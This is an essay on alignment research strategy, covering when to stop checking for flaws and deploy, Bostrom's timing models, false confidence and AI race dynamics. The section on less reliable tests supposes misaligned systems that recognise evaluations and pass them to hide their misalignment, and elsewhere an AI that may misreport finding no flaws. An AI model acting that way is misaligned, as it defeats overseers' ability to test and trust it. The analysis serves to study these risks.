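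Checkers in these fields can often confirm a flaw by running the attack, which alignment researchers mostly can't do. The AES attack, however, required far too much computation to run. Claude found it in a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Many claims about flaws in an alignment method will be at least as hard to settle, so λ has to include the time needed to convince people that a flaw is real.

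### Other uses for the time

Researchers could build a second solution that works for different reasons instead of searching for flaws in the first. Suppose each solution has a 30% chance of being flawed, the flaws are independent, and either solution is enough to keep the system safe. The chance that both fail is then 9%, which is lower than repeated checking can achieve if it can never find more than 60% of flaws. Shared flaws reduce this benefit, as they do for the ten papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagine. If there is a 10% chance of a flaw that defeats both solutions, and each still has a 30% chance of failing overall, the chance that both fail rises to 14%.

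Cryptographers can combine an old signature scheme with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. Bernstein (2026) estimates that combining them would leave far fewer breakable keys than the new scheme alone, even years after the first quantum attack. Two alignment methods may be harder to combine, since one kind of training can undo another. But a second method that can't be combined with the first is still useful as a spare, because a developer that finds a flaw in the first can switch to it instead of starting a repair from scratch.

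Extending a solution to stronger systems is useful when those systems arrive, whether or not the original has a flaw. On Leike's step-by-step path, such extension is most of the work. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, model safety research as a stock that loses about 3% of its value each year. They guessed that between 1% and 30% of research on the language models of the time would still be useful if AGI arrived in 2050. Extending a solution may also expose a flaw in the original, if the method starts to fail on a slightly stronger system.

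Making a solution cheaper persuades more developers to use it, but doesn't change the probability that it has a flaw. Shlegeris's guess about methods that companies don't use suggests that wider adoption could matter a great deal. HAWK's designers could have restored its security by doubling the size of its keys, but that would have removed much of its appeal. They withdrew the scheme the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026). Companies in a race might likewise abandon an alignment method if repairing it doubled its cost. However, wider adoption also means that any remaining flaw will end up in more systems.

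### Flaws that come to light too late

Finding a flaw is useful only if someone can still act on it. Suppose that a repair takes six months and that dangerous AI will arrive in twelve, whether or not the repair is ready. If the checks can find 60% of flaws, they have about an 8% chance of finding one in the first six months and about a 4.5% chance of finding one in the last six, too late to repair it. Doubling the rate of discovery would raise the chance of finding a flaw in time from 8% to nearly 13%. Halving the repair time would raise it to nearly 11%, so preparing for repairs can be worth almost as much as searching faster.

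Finding a flaw late can still help if the developer can postpone deployment or limit the system to uses the flaw doesn't affect. The developer then has to weigh the flaw against the downsides of waiting. If a rival is about to deploy a system with the same flaw, knowing about it may make no difference.

In software, searching harder for flaws now mostly adds to a backlog, because people already find flaws much faster than they fix them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the people who maintain the affected programs, and knew of fixes for 629. Even this 12% may be too high, since the security firm VulnCheck had earlier found only 202 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger when the company's own dashboard gave 421. Anthropic's models had also produced nearly 38,000 candidate flaws, of which outside firms had reviewed 6,376.

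### The value of an early finish

In the earlier illustration of the deadline model, finishing a month early added 0.4 percentage points to the chance of success, all of it from cases where the field would otherwise have just missed the deadline. With hidden flaws, the month can also be useful when the field would have been early anyway, because checkers can use it. Let q be the share of flaws they can find and R the time a repair takes, and let g(−s) be the probability density of finishing s months before the deadline. If every repair works and checking continues until the deadline, finishing earlier by a short time Δ is worth about

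Δ × [(1 − p) g(0) + p q λ ∫ e^(−λ(s − R)) g(−s) ds]

where the integral covers all values of s above R.

The first term is the old value, reduced because a flawed solution that arrives just in time doesn't help. With p = 30%, it is 0.28 points for a month. The second term is the value of the extra checking. With q = 60%, λ = 0.1 and a six-month repair, it adds about 0.07 points, for a total of 0.35 points.

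So the total is slightly lower than before, but the extra month is worth more to a field that expects to finish early. If apparent completion comes exactly a year before the deadline, an extra month adds about 0.9 points here, compared with nothing in the deadline model. This gain depends on the developer using the month to check the solution. A developer that deploys as soon as the solution appears complete would only deploy a month earlier.

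### The case for doing something else

Nobody can keep checking forever, and the returns do shrink. In Cook and Corlouer's model of safety spending, further work always has some value, because the probability of success keeps rising along an S-shaped curve as the field becomes better prepared. But a small improvement in preparedness adds only about a third as much to the chance of success when that chance is 90% as when it is 50%, and about 4% as much when it is 99%. Cook and Corlouer also assume that doubling a year's research spending increases the research gained by only 23%. However, the funders in their model always know how prepared the field is, so it leaves out the possibility that they have been misled.

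Researchers could also spend their time on other problems. Transformer reported that Garriga-Alonso saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, a reasonable view if p is small. At p = 2%, the first month of checking has only about a 0.2% chance of finding a flaw, and a good researcher can probably find something better to do. But Hubinger argues that the evidence so far does not rule out alignment being as hard as the Apollo programme, and Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Since they have all seen much the same test results, part of their disagreement must be about how many of the important flaws those tests could have revealed.

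The hardest objection to answer is that some checks can only be run on the future system itself. If the main difficulties appear only in systems smarter than people, as Leike, Hubinger and Greenblatt expect, then λ may be close to zero today for the flaws that matter most. We would then learn little about those flaws from another year of checking existing models. It may be better to prepare tests and repair methods in advance, and to leave enough time between training the new system and deploying it.

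The discovery of flaws could become much faster in that interval, as it did for HAWK once a stronger AI could look for them. But anyone can confirm the HAWK attack by running it. If the stronger AI is also the system whose alignment is in doubt, developers will have no comparable way to confirm its report that it found nothing wrong.

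## Deciding when to stop researching and deploy

A developer that cannot confirm that its system is safe must still choose between deploying it and doing more research. Deploying too early may cause a catastrophe that more work would have prevented, while waiting too long denies people the benefits and leaves them exposed to dangers that a safe system could have removed. The developer needs a stopping rule, which is a rule for deciding whether to deploy or continue research given the evidence so far.

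In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists face a similar choice whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. Showing that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should require much stronger evidence than showing that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

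Let r be the residual risk, the probability of catastrophe if the developer deploys now. Let C be the harm from deploying an unsafe system and D the harm from holding back a safe one. Deploying does less expected harm if

r < D / (C + D)

If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should deploy at any risk below 1%. If it is a million times as bad, the risk limit is about one in a million. Two people who weigh these harms differently can therefore agree about every test result and still disagree about whether alignment is solved well enough.

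Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected that scientists can report a probability and leave the decision to others. A safety team could likewise give the company's board a risk estimate instead of declaring the system safe. But Rudner had already argued that anyone who reports a probability accepts that the estimate is good enough. The team would therefore still have to decide how much checking the estimate needs.

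### When the risk is known

Rudner's argument leaves out time. Research should lower the risk, which gives the developer a reason to wait even if deploying now would be better than never deploying. Suppose that everyone knows the residual risk and that it falls at a steady rate g, so that r(t) = r₀e^(−gt). Suppose also that in each year of waiting there is a hazard m that something else ruins the outcome. If the developer deploys at time t, the chance of success is

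e^(−mt) × (1 − r(t))

Waiting for a short time Δ costs the developer a fraction mΔ of its chance of success, but lowers the residual risk by g × r × Δ. These effects balance when the risk has fallen to

r* = m / (g + m)

The developer should wait while the risk is above r* and deploy once it falls to r*. The starting risk determines how long this takes but does not change r*.

For illustration, let the risk start at 50%, with g = 0.5 and m = 2.5% a year. The developer should deploy after 4.7 years, when the risk has fallen to 4.8%, and its overall chance of success is 85%. Deploying two years too early would lower that chance by 3.3 percentage points, and deploying two years too late would lower it by 1.6. Deploying four years too early would lower it by 21 points, and four years too late by 5. With these numbers, a developer unsure of the best date should lean towards waiting.

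The answer depends heavily on what m measures. If m is a person's yearly chance of dying, it is roughly 2.5% for someone with 40 years left to live. If the developer cares only about whether humanity survives, m is the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys it, which might be more like 0.1%. The developer should then wait about 11 years, until the risk from deploying is 0.2%.

Binder reached the same condition in 2021 without assuming any particular pattern of progress. As Bostrom (2026) summarizes it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best time to deploy is when the proportional rate at which safety improves equals the background hazard, where safety is the chance that the system is aligned (1 − r). If the hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, waiting forever means certain catastrophe, so someone who cares only about eventual success should deploy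 at some point, however dangerous the system is.

The condition is met when more waiting would do more harm than good, but the system may still be very dangerous then. Suppose 10 points of the original 50% risk come from flaws that research can't remove, like the undiscoverable flaws in the model of further checking. The best time to deploy hardly changes, at 4.5 years, but the risk at that time is 14%. A developer that didn't know about those flaws would deploy about three months later, also at a risk of about 14%, believing it was 4.8%.

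### Bostrom's case for short waits

Nick Bostrom is a philosopher best known for warning about threats to humanity's survival, including AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* asks what timing would be best for people who are already alive. Bostrom assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that an aligned superintelligence would cure ageing and give them about 1,400. If the only choice is between launching now and never launching, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

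1 − 40 / 1400 ≈ 97%

When waiting can lower the risk, the launch threshold is close to the one given by the earlier formula. If m₀ is the yearly hazard of death before a launch and m₁ is the much lower hazard after a successful one, people should launch once the risk falls to (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + g). The formula subtracts m₁ because the years people live before the launch also count. In the earlier illustration, this lowers the threshold only from 4.8% to 4.6%.

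*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for a range of starting risks and defines progress as the share of the remaining risk that a year of research removes.

| Yearly safety progress | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch at once | launch at once | launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
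| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When alignment research is fast, a short wait is enough, but when it is very slow, waiting is usually not worthwhile. If research cuts the risk by 1% a year, a year's wait lowers a 50% risk by only half a point, while about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes in that time. Under the formula, it is then better to launch immediately at any risk below about 69%. Slow alignment research can therefore be a reason to launch sooner, because everyone alive today will otherwise die, whereas in a deadline model it is a reason to want dangerous AI to arrive later.

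Some of these results are sensitive to the model's assumptions. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay for a 50% risk and 1% progress a year rises from zero to 29 years. If life after a successful launch is also twice as good, the best delay returns to zero. If extra years of life also matter less to people who already have many, it becomes 4.4 years. With 50% progress a year, the same changes keep the delay between 3.2 and 3.9 years. So the model is fairly informative if we already know that research is going quickly, and much less so if it is going slowly.

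The version with all three changes still accepts a lot of risk. If the starting risk is 50% and research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, people launch when there is still a 21% chance that everyone dies. If research removes 50% each year, they launch when that chance is 4%.

### The gains from studying the real system

Some checks may only be possible on the future system itself, and Bostrom includes this in a more elaborate model. Once AGI exists, researchers can study the actual system, run it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their work. Bostrom expects this to bring a burst of progress, a "safety windfall", before the easier problems run out.

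In the main scenarios, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available, and 25% a year for the next year. Progress then slows to 5% or 10% a year for five years, and to 2% a year from then on. With 5% progress in the five-year phase, the best pause is 1.3 years if the risk is 50% when AGI arrives, and 6.3 years if the risk is 80% or more.

Across Bostrom's eight scenarios, the best pause is very often 3.6 months, 1.3 years or 6.3 years, which are the points at which Bostrom assumes that progress slows down. The model therefore supports pausing for as long as rapid progress lasts, but gives no evidence of how long that will be. Even the best pause can leave a high risk of killing everyone. In a scenario where that risk starts at 50% and the best pause is 1.3 years, the assumed progress reduces it only to 26%.

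The windfall starts only when AGI exists, so it can be best to reach AGI faster and then pause for a while. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, where AGI would normally take five years and the starting risk is 50%, people do best if they can have AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

The windfall is the part of the model that most needs evidence. Researchers will surely learn a lot from the real system, but some of the windfall is supposed to come from the system's own help, which is worth less if they can't tell whether the system is aligned. Bowkis and colleagues also worry that AI research may make people more confident without making the next system much safer. If the windfall turns out to be small, reaching AGI faster will only have used up time.

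The best length for a pause also depends on conditions during it. Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of AGI could make the world more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, and greater danger favours a shorter pause. Medical progress would favour a longer one. If people became confident that treatments would soon slow ageing by 90%, they might prefer to wait 50 years for AI to become much safer, since most of them would live to see it.

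### When the risk is unknown

Software companies have long dealt with a milder version of the same decision. They don't know how many bugs remain in a program, but they learn something from the bugs they find. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule that the statisticians Dalal and Mallows published in 1988. Suppose that testers find each bug at rate μ, that testing costs f per week, and that finding a bug before the release instead of afterwards saves c. If the testers have found k bugs after t weeks, they should stop once

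(f / c) × (e^(μt) − 1) / μ ≥ k

If testers have found k bugs by time t, and μ is the rate at which each bug tends to be found, about k / (e^(μt) − 1) bugs probably remain. The testers should stop when the bugs they expect to find in the next week are no longer worth another week of testing.

Suppose μ is 0.1 a week and a week of testing costs as much as letting two bugs through. After ten weeks, the limit is 34 bugs found. If the testers have found 100, about 58 remain and they should continue. If they have found 30, about 17 remain and the company should release the program.

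Releasing a program with 17 bugs is sensible if the company can fix them later. A developer that fears an irreversible catastrophe would use a far larger c and test for much longer. But if testers have found no bugs, under Dalal and Mallows's formula they should stop immediately, however large c is. The formula is an approximation for programs with many bugs, so it isn't suited to this case. An AI developer that has never seen a catastrophic failure has to start from a prior belief about how likely one is.

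In Bostrom's model of safety testing, the developer starts out believing that the risk when AGI becomes available is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Research lowers the risk on the same schedule as before, and researchers run a test each time it has fallen by another 20%. The system fails the test with a probability equal to its current risk. After each result, the developer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and decides whether to launch or wait.

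To see how much one test can do, ignore the safety progress between tests. The average of the seven levels is 50%. A system with risk r passes with probability 1 − r, so after one pass each level gets a weight proportional to 1 − r, and the expected risk is

Σ r(1 − r) / Σ (1 − r) = 0.685 / 3.5 ≈ 20%

After a second pass, the weights are (1 − r)² and the expected risk is 12%. If the system fails the first test instead, the expected risk rises to 80%, and a pass on the next test only brings it back to 50%.

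A developer that responds to these results can launch a safe system early and hold back a dangerous one. In the scenario where AGI is available immediately and progress later slows to 5% a year, the average delay is 1.4 years if the initial risk is really 1%, 4.9 years if it is 50%, and 8.9 years if it is 99%. Averaged over all seven levels of initial risk, the delay is 5.05 years and the risk at launch is 20.6%, compared with 3.9 years and 22.9% for the best fixed pause without tests.

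Testing can also make it worthwhile to accept more risk. If progress slows only to 10% a year, tests shorten the average delay from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raise the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. People are still better off on average because they don't spend years waiting for a system that has repeatedly passed its tests.

The overall gains are small, at most 3.6% in Bostrom's measure of expected benefit, partly because tests are rare in the model. With 5% progress, the assumed schedule allows only two tests in the first 1.3 years and four in the first 6.3 years, while real developers can run thousands a day. Bostrom also notes that tests can show researchers what to work on next, which the model leaves out.

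### If the tests are less reliable

In other ways, Bostrom's tests are much better than real ones. A system fails them exactly as often as it would cause a catastrophe if launched, so each test is effectively a harmless trial of the launch. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that anyone could run such a trial safely.

The developer also has to know how often dangerous systems pass. Suppose a system fails only half as often as its true risk implies. After two passes, the expected risk is 31%, but a developer that trusts the test completely will calculate 12%. Now suppose the tests work as Bostrom describes, except that systems at the three highest risk levels recognise every test and pass it.

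| Clean passes | Expected risk if the test works as Bostrom assumes | If systems fail half as often | If the three most dangerous kinds always pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 51% |
| 2 | 12% | 31% | 53% |

In the last column, the expected risk rises with each pass because a fairly safe system sometimes fails, while a deceptive one never does, so a perfect record makes deception slightly more likely. No real system is this simple, and Leike thinks evaluation awareness has mattered little so far. But the mathematician Olle Häggström, who criticises Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead!*, warns that a misaligned superintelligence is likely to understand its situation well enough to hide its misalignment.

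Bostrom's tests are also independent of one another, given the true risk. If a second test always gives the same result as the first, it adds no information and the expected risk stays at 20%. This matters more for real developers, whose thousands of tests may all miss the same problem.

Software researchers ran into related problems. The exact rules from 1988 required testers to know how the rate of finding faults was distributed, and Dalal and Mallows considered variants without that assumption in *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990). In *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code* (1994), Dalal and McIntosh criticised the common assumption that a program stays the same during testing. AI developers retrain their systems in response to test results, so a system may have passed its earlier tests before the latest changes. In Bostrom's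 model those changes always lower the risk by a known amount, but in practice they may introduce a new flaw.

### People who don't yet exist

Bostrom bases his calculations on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist, so he treats the deaths of eight billion people as the whole loss from human extinction. He describes this view as one component of a more plausible position and does not endorse it as a complete ethics.

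In the online discussion of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic argued that earlier generations could have used the same reasoning to gamble humanity's future on remote chances of immortality, and that humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago if they had. Another critic imagined a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% about 1,400 more years each. Bostrom's simplest model rates this the same as a launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of giving everyone those 1,400 years. Most people would be horrified by the first launch, even though it would leave survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom answered that the simple model calculates only the effect on life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable, and that many people also care about inequality between those who live and those who die.

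The same critic recalculated the delays for people who would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and progress of 10% a year, the best delay grows from 8 months to 11 years, which lowers life expectancy from 1,120 years to 1,008 and the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%. If people would give up half their life expectancy, every delay in Bostrom's basic table becomes at least 28 years. The method is crude, and a longer wait is wasted if research makes no progress, but it shows that even a modest concern for future generations can lengthen the best delay from months to years.

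The earlier formula gives a similar result. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls slowly, with g = 0.1. A developer that uses the 2.5% hazard of individual death should deploy after about 9 years, when the risk has fallen to 20%. One that cares only about humanity's survival, and puts the yearly hazard of extinction from other causes at 0.1%, should wait 39 years, until the risk is 1%.

That lower hazard may be too optimistic if the world becomes more dangerous during the wait. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, consider dangers that depend on the current level of technology, such as a widespread ability to engineer pathogens. If humanity moves through a dangerous range of technology twice as fast, it faces the danger for half as long. They conclude that faster technological progress usually makes long-term survival more likely. But taking a particular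 risky step earlier, such as launching a superintelligence, doesn't change the risk of that step unless waiting would have made it safer. Their result also concerns faster progress in every technology at once, so it doesn't show that hurrying AI in particular is safer. It is mainly a reason not to assume that m is close to zero.

How much people care about future generations is also disputed. One of Bostrom's defenders cited falling birth rates and a survey in which people did not at first judge human extinction to be uniquely bad. A critic replied that almost any politician would be appalled if everyone became infertile, even if those alive were sure to lead happy lives. Both could be right, since people may care much more about their own families than about distant descendants and still care a great deal about whether humanity has descendants at all.

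Häggström doubts that most people would accept Bostrom's trade even for themselves. He expects they would turn down life to the age of 1,000 if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. This is a guess, and people who are old or seriously ill may well feel differently. In Bostrom's own analysis, they have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable.

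### Who makes the decision

In all of these models, a single decision-maker can choose the date. Häggström objects that Bostrom never discusses consent, and thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. If he is right, a developer that finds the best date for humanity still has no authority to act on it alone.

Bostrom accepts that nobody controls the timing in practice. A developer could use its lead over competitors to pause, but Bostrom thinks present leads are a few months, too short for a 1.3-year pause. Governments could impose a longer pause, though it might drive the work to less careful countries or become permanent. Even without a formal ban, a pause could go on too long if the people in charge, and each of their successors, are healthy enough to prefer waiting.

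Testing helps a company decide whether to deploy only if it is willing and able to hold back a system that fails. Even a company that takes the risk seriously may deploy a system that failed if it believes a less careful rival is about to launch anyway.

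## How false confidence adds risk

Successful safety research can lead to a premature release if it fixes only the problems that the people in charge can see. Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that much alignment work may be doing this.

### Problems that leaders can and cannot see

Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow deployment while it appears unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders and policymakers may well allow deployment before it is solved. Real problems can fall anywhere in between.

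Solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay deployment, so researchers have less time for the illegible problems that remain. Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe, much like work that makes AI more capable. Making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then wait for a solution.

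Suppose visible problems contribute 15 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, hidden problems contribute 20, and the developer deploys once the visible risk is down to 5 points. If research removes 10 points of visible risk, the developer deploys, believing the total risk is 5% when it is 25%. Without that research, the developer would still be waiting. But if the developer would have deployed anyway, the research reduces the risk from 35% to 25%.

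Usually nobody will know which of these cases applies. Let a be the probability that the developer would deploy now even without the research, and let w be the eventual risk of catastrophe if it waits instead. The research lowers the total risk if

a × 35% + (1 − a) × w > 25%

If w is 10%, a has to be above 60% for the research to increase risk. If w is more than 25%, perhaps because nobody would use the extra time to look for hidden problems, the research helps whatever a is. So Dai's argument depends on leaders responding to visible problems and researchers using the delay well. The order of the work also matters, because if researchers removed the hidden problems first, the developer in this example would deploy at a true risk of 5%.

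The danger is greatest if catastrophic failures have different causes from everyday ones. Fixing a coding assistant that deletes files also makes a later, far more capable system safer if the same cause would lead that system to seize control. If the causes are unrelated, the fix only removes an embarrassing fault that might have kept the product off the market.

Alignment research can also speed up AI development without misleading anyone. In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Andrew Critch (2024) points out that companies will use any method that makes AI do what people want, both to ship products faster and to build better tools for their own engineers. An obedient coding assistant will help build an unsafe AGI if its user asks. Critch thinks alignment advances almost always bring AGI closer and sometimes make humanity less safe. He doesn't equate the two, because an AGI that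 arrives later might have much more spare computing power to exploit.

Governments may also respond to this research. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* quotes Karnofsky, who expects policy to depend partly on how tractable alignment looks.

### What Dai's readers disputed

Several readers attacked the assumption that powerful people will want to stop AI development if they can see unsolved alignment problems. One of them, who named this the "halt assumption", wrote that such problems are plainly visible now and nobody is stopping. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself MechaHitler, the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another reader expected pressure from competitors to make leaders deploy even a system with a demonstrated 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

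Dai replied that the argument still works for problems that do hold back deployment. Dai thinks that for most AI companies these include a model saying it wants to cause human extinction or helping terrorists build biological weapons. With this reply the argument holds, but it no longer covers famous problems that delay nobody. One reader thought Carlsmith's new job addressed such a problem. In that reader's view, Anthropic would be very unlikely to delay a model over a mediocre document setting out its intended behaviour, so without Carlsmith dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, with a worse document.

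Another objection is that people often discover less legible problems by working on legible ones. Dai expected this objection from Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, who has defended work on today's models as a source of knowledge and skills for aligning much stronger ones. Dai would ask whether there are even less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. But problems also tend to become easier to solve once experimenters can demonstrate them, which is when leaders begin to notice them, so someone who always avoided legible problems would leave each one just as it became easier to solve. Work on legible problems can also give leaders a reason for caution that they can understand, for instance if attackers keep defeating every new defence against misuse.

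The first commenter, apparently the alignment researcher John Wentworth, worried less about false confidence than about research that makes the hidden problems worse. His main example was training on human feedback. In the illustration, research that removed 10 points of visible risk and added 12 of hidden risk would do harm even if the developer was certain to deploy. Wentworth was suspicious of any argument that a plainly good thing is bad because other people will respond badly to it. Dai answered that the usual case against making AI more capable has the same form, because a more capable AI also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

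### How people respond to added safety

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, an effect researchers call risk compensation. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to AI companies that can give up some safety for better performance. As Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains, a safety breakthrough lets a company build the same system at less risk, or build a more powerful and riskier one to beat its rivals. The second choice can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

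A much simpler model than theirs, with only one developer, shows how. Suppose the developer chooses a level of performance x, gains x if all goes well, and causes a disaster that leaves it with nothing with probability kx. Better safety methods lower k. The expected gain is

x × (1 − kx)

which is largest when x = 1 / (2k). The probability of disaster is then 50% whatever k is, because a developer whose methods become twice as safe builds a system that performs twice as well. Now add a limit, and suppose that nobody can yet build a system with a performance above 10.

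| Risk per unit of performance (k) | Developer that weighs the risk | Developer that ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | performance 5, risk 50% | performance 10, risk 100% |
| 0.05 | performance 10, risk 50% | performance 10, risk 50% |
| 0.025 | performance 10, risk 25% | performance 10, risk 25% |

The reckless developer is already at the limit, so every safety improvement makes its system safer. The other developer uses the first improvement entirely to increase performance, and its system becomes safer only once the developer reaches the limit.

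Modeling Cooperation describes the same pattern in the full model. Safety research may help most when companies care little about safety, and small advances may achieve nothing when companies care somewhat. An advance can raise the total risk only under two restrictive assumptions, which Modeling Cooperation thinks are highly unlikely to hold. That should reassure people about ordinary risk compensation, in which companies know how much risk they are taking. But Dai worries about companies that think they are taking a 5% risk when it is really 25%.

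Studies of ordinary safety equipment mostly count against the strict form of risk compensation theory. *Questioning risk compensation*, a Danish study of HIV prevention drugs, takes that form to mean that riskier behaviour completely cancels any gain in safety. The economist Sam Peltzman reached a similar conclusion about American car safety standards in 1975, but *Give PrEP a chance*, another paper on HIV prevention, notes that later work proved his results wrong. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared seat belt use and deaths across the United States. They found that seat belts saved lives, though significantly fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that drivers compensated by driving less carefully. The findings on helmets are mixed. According to the literature review in *Are car safety systems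 associated with more speeding violations?* (2023), one study found that men cycled faster with a helmet and another found no effect on speed, while a meta-analysis found that helmets protect cyclists from injury.

*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) is closer to Dai's concern. Participants wore either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, each fitted with what they were told was an eye tracker. Those in helmets scored higher on laboratory measures of risk taking, although a helmet could not protect them from anything in the task. Success on one safety problem might likewise make a company more relaxed about unrelated ones, but a short laboratory task is weak evidence about how a company makes decisions.

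All these studies measure how people behave once they have decided to do something risky, while Dai's argument is about whether they decide to do it at all. A driver who speeds up a little in a safer car may still be safer overall. But someone who drives in a blizzard only because the car has new brakes is in more danger than if they had stayed at home. Drivers also risk their own lives, while most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no say in the decision.

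### Competition as a reason to deploy anyway

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people in a race respond to risk. The 338 participants played a game in pairs, choosing safe or unsafe development in each round. Unsafe development paid more and moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of 1, but it raised the chance of a setback that could spoil a win or a tie. That chance could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

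Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at higher risk, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. Participants chose unsafe development more often after their rival had done so and when they had fallen behind. These last two findings come from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran after their main predictions had failed, and a game between strangers differs from a decision made by a company's board. Still, if people respond so little to a risk that they bear themselves and that the rules spell out, it is hard to be confident that a company would stop because of a risk that falls mostly on others.

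Theoretical models differ on this point. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers three companies that each gain by arriving first and bear only part of the danger they create. In the main scenario, the race carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, compared with 4.1% if a common rule set the pace for everyone. Requiring each company to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, instead of the assumed 5%, would reduce the risk of the race to 53.6%. These figures are illustrations, not forecasts, but safety work clearly helps in a world like this. However, Gan describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms keep racing forever if the risk is low and cannot do so if it is high. In that world, making AI look safer could keep a race going.

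Governments could face similar pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control over AI rather than fall behind a rival.

The evidence suggests that a, the probability of deployment regardless, is fairly high for the systems companies sell today, but it could be lower for more dangerous ones. One of Dai's readers pointed out that current releases aren't that dangerous, so a company's willingness to ship them with known flaws may be weak evidence of what it would do with a system that could kill the company's staff.

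### Several developers, one mistake

So far only one developer has had to be right. Suppose now that ten developers are considering the same alignment methods, that the methods don't work, and that each developer has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that they do. If the judgements are independent, the chance that at least one developer makes the mistake is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%

When any member of a group can take a step alone, whether anyone takes it depends on the most optimistic member, even if everyone means well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016.

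Real developers' judgements won't be independent, because they read the same papers and use similar tests. In the extreme case where all ten always reach the same verdict, the chance that at least one is wrong falls to 5%. In a case in between, there might be a 4% chance that a shared flaw in the evidence misleads everyone. Otherwise, the developers make independent errors, at a rate that brings each one's total chance of a mistake to 5%.

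| Who has to declare success before anyone deploys | Independent errors | 4% chance of a shared flaw | Identical verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one developer | 40% | 14% | 5% |
| At least six of the ten | about 1 in 360,000 | 4% | 5% |
| All ten | about 1 in 10 trillion | 4% | 5% |

Correlation therefore lowers the risk when any developer can go ahead alone, as is the case now. But requiring several developers to agree doesn't protect against a flaw they share, just as adding more papers based on the same theory doesn't. It would also let one overcautious developer hold back a safe system.

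Even without a formal rule, a developer can learn from the others' doubts. Suppose that the methods have a 50% chance of working, and that a developer recognizes working methods 90% of the time and wrongly approves failed ones 5% of the time. A developer that approves the methods should be about 95% confident that they work. If one equally good, independent judge disagrees, that confidence should fall to 65%, and if two disagree, to 17%. In practice, a rival's silence is hard to interpret, because the rival may have found a problem or its product may just not be ready.

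Six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to Gan, it commits them to safety controls and audits but contains no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Shared audits could make the companies' judgements more alike, which should reduce the chance that one of them goes ahead because of a mistake only it has made. But a flaw that all the auditors miss would still mislead every company. Gan expects the accord not to slow the race, because each company still gains as much from moving faster. A company that slows down alone also achieves little, because its rivals slow down by less than it does.

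### Showing what an assessment left out

Dai's remedy is to make hidden problems visible. In the first illustration, a researcher who convinced the developer that the 20 percentage points of hidden risk were real would raise the visible risk from 5% to 25%, and the developer would wait. But this remedy, as much as the original worry, depends on the assumption that developers will halt when they see too much risk. If companies would deploy anyway, explaining a problem to their leaders achieves little unless it persuades somebody to fix it, and solving visible problems becomes useful again.

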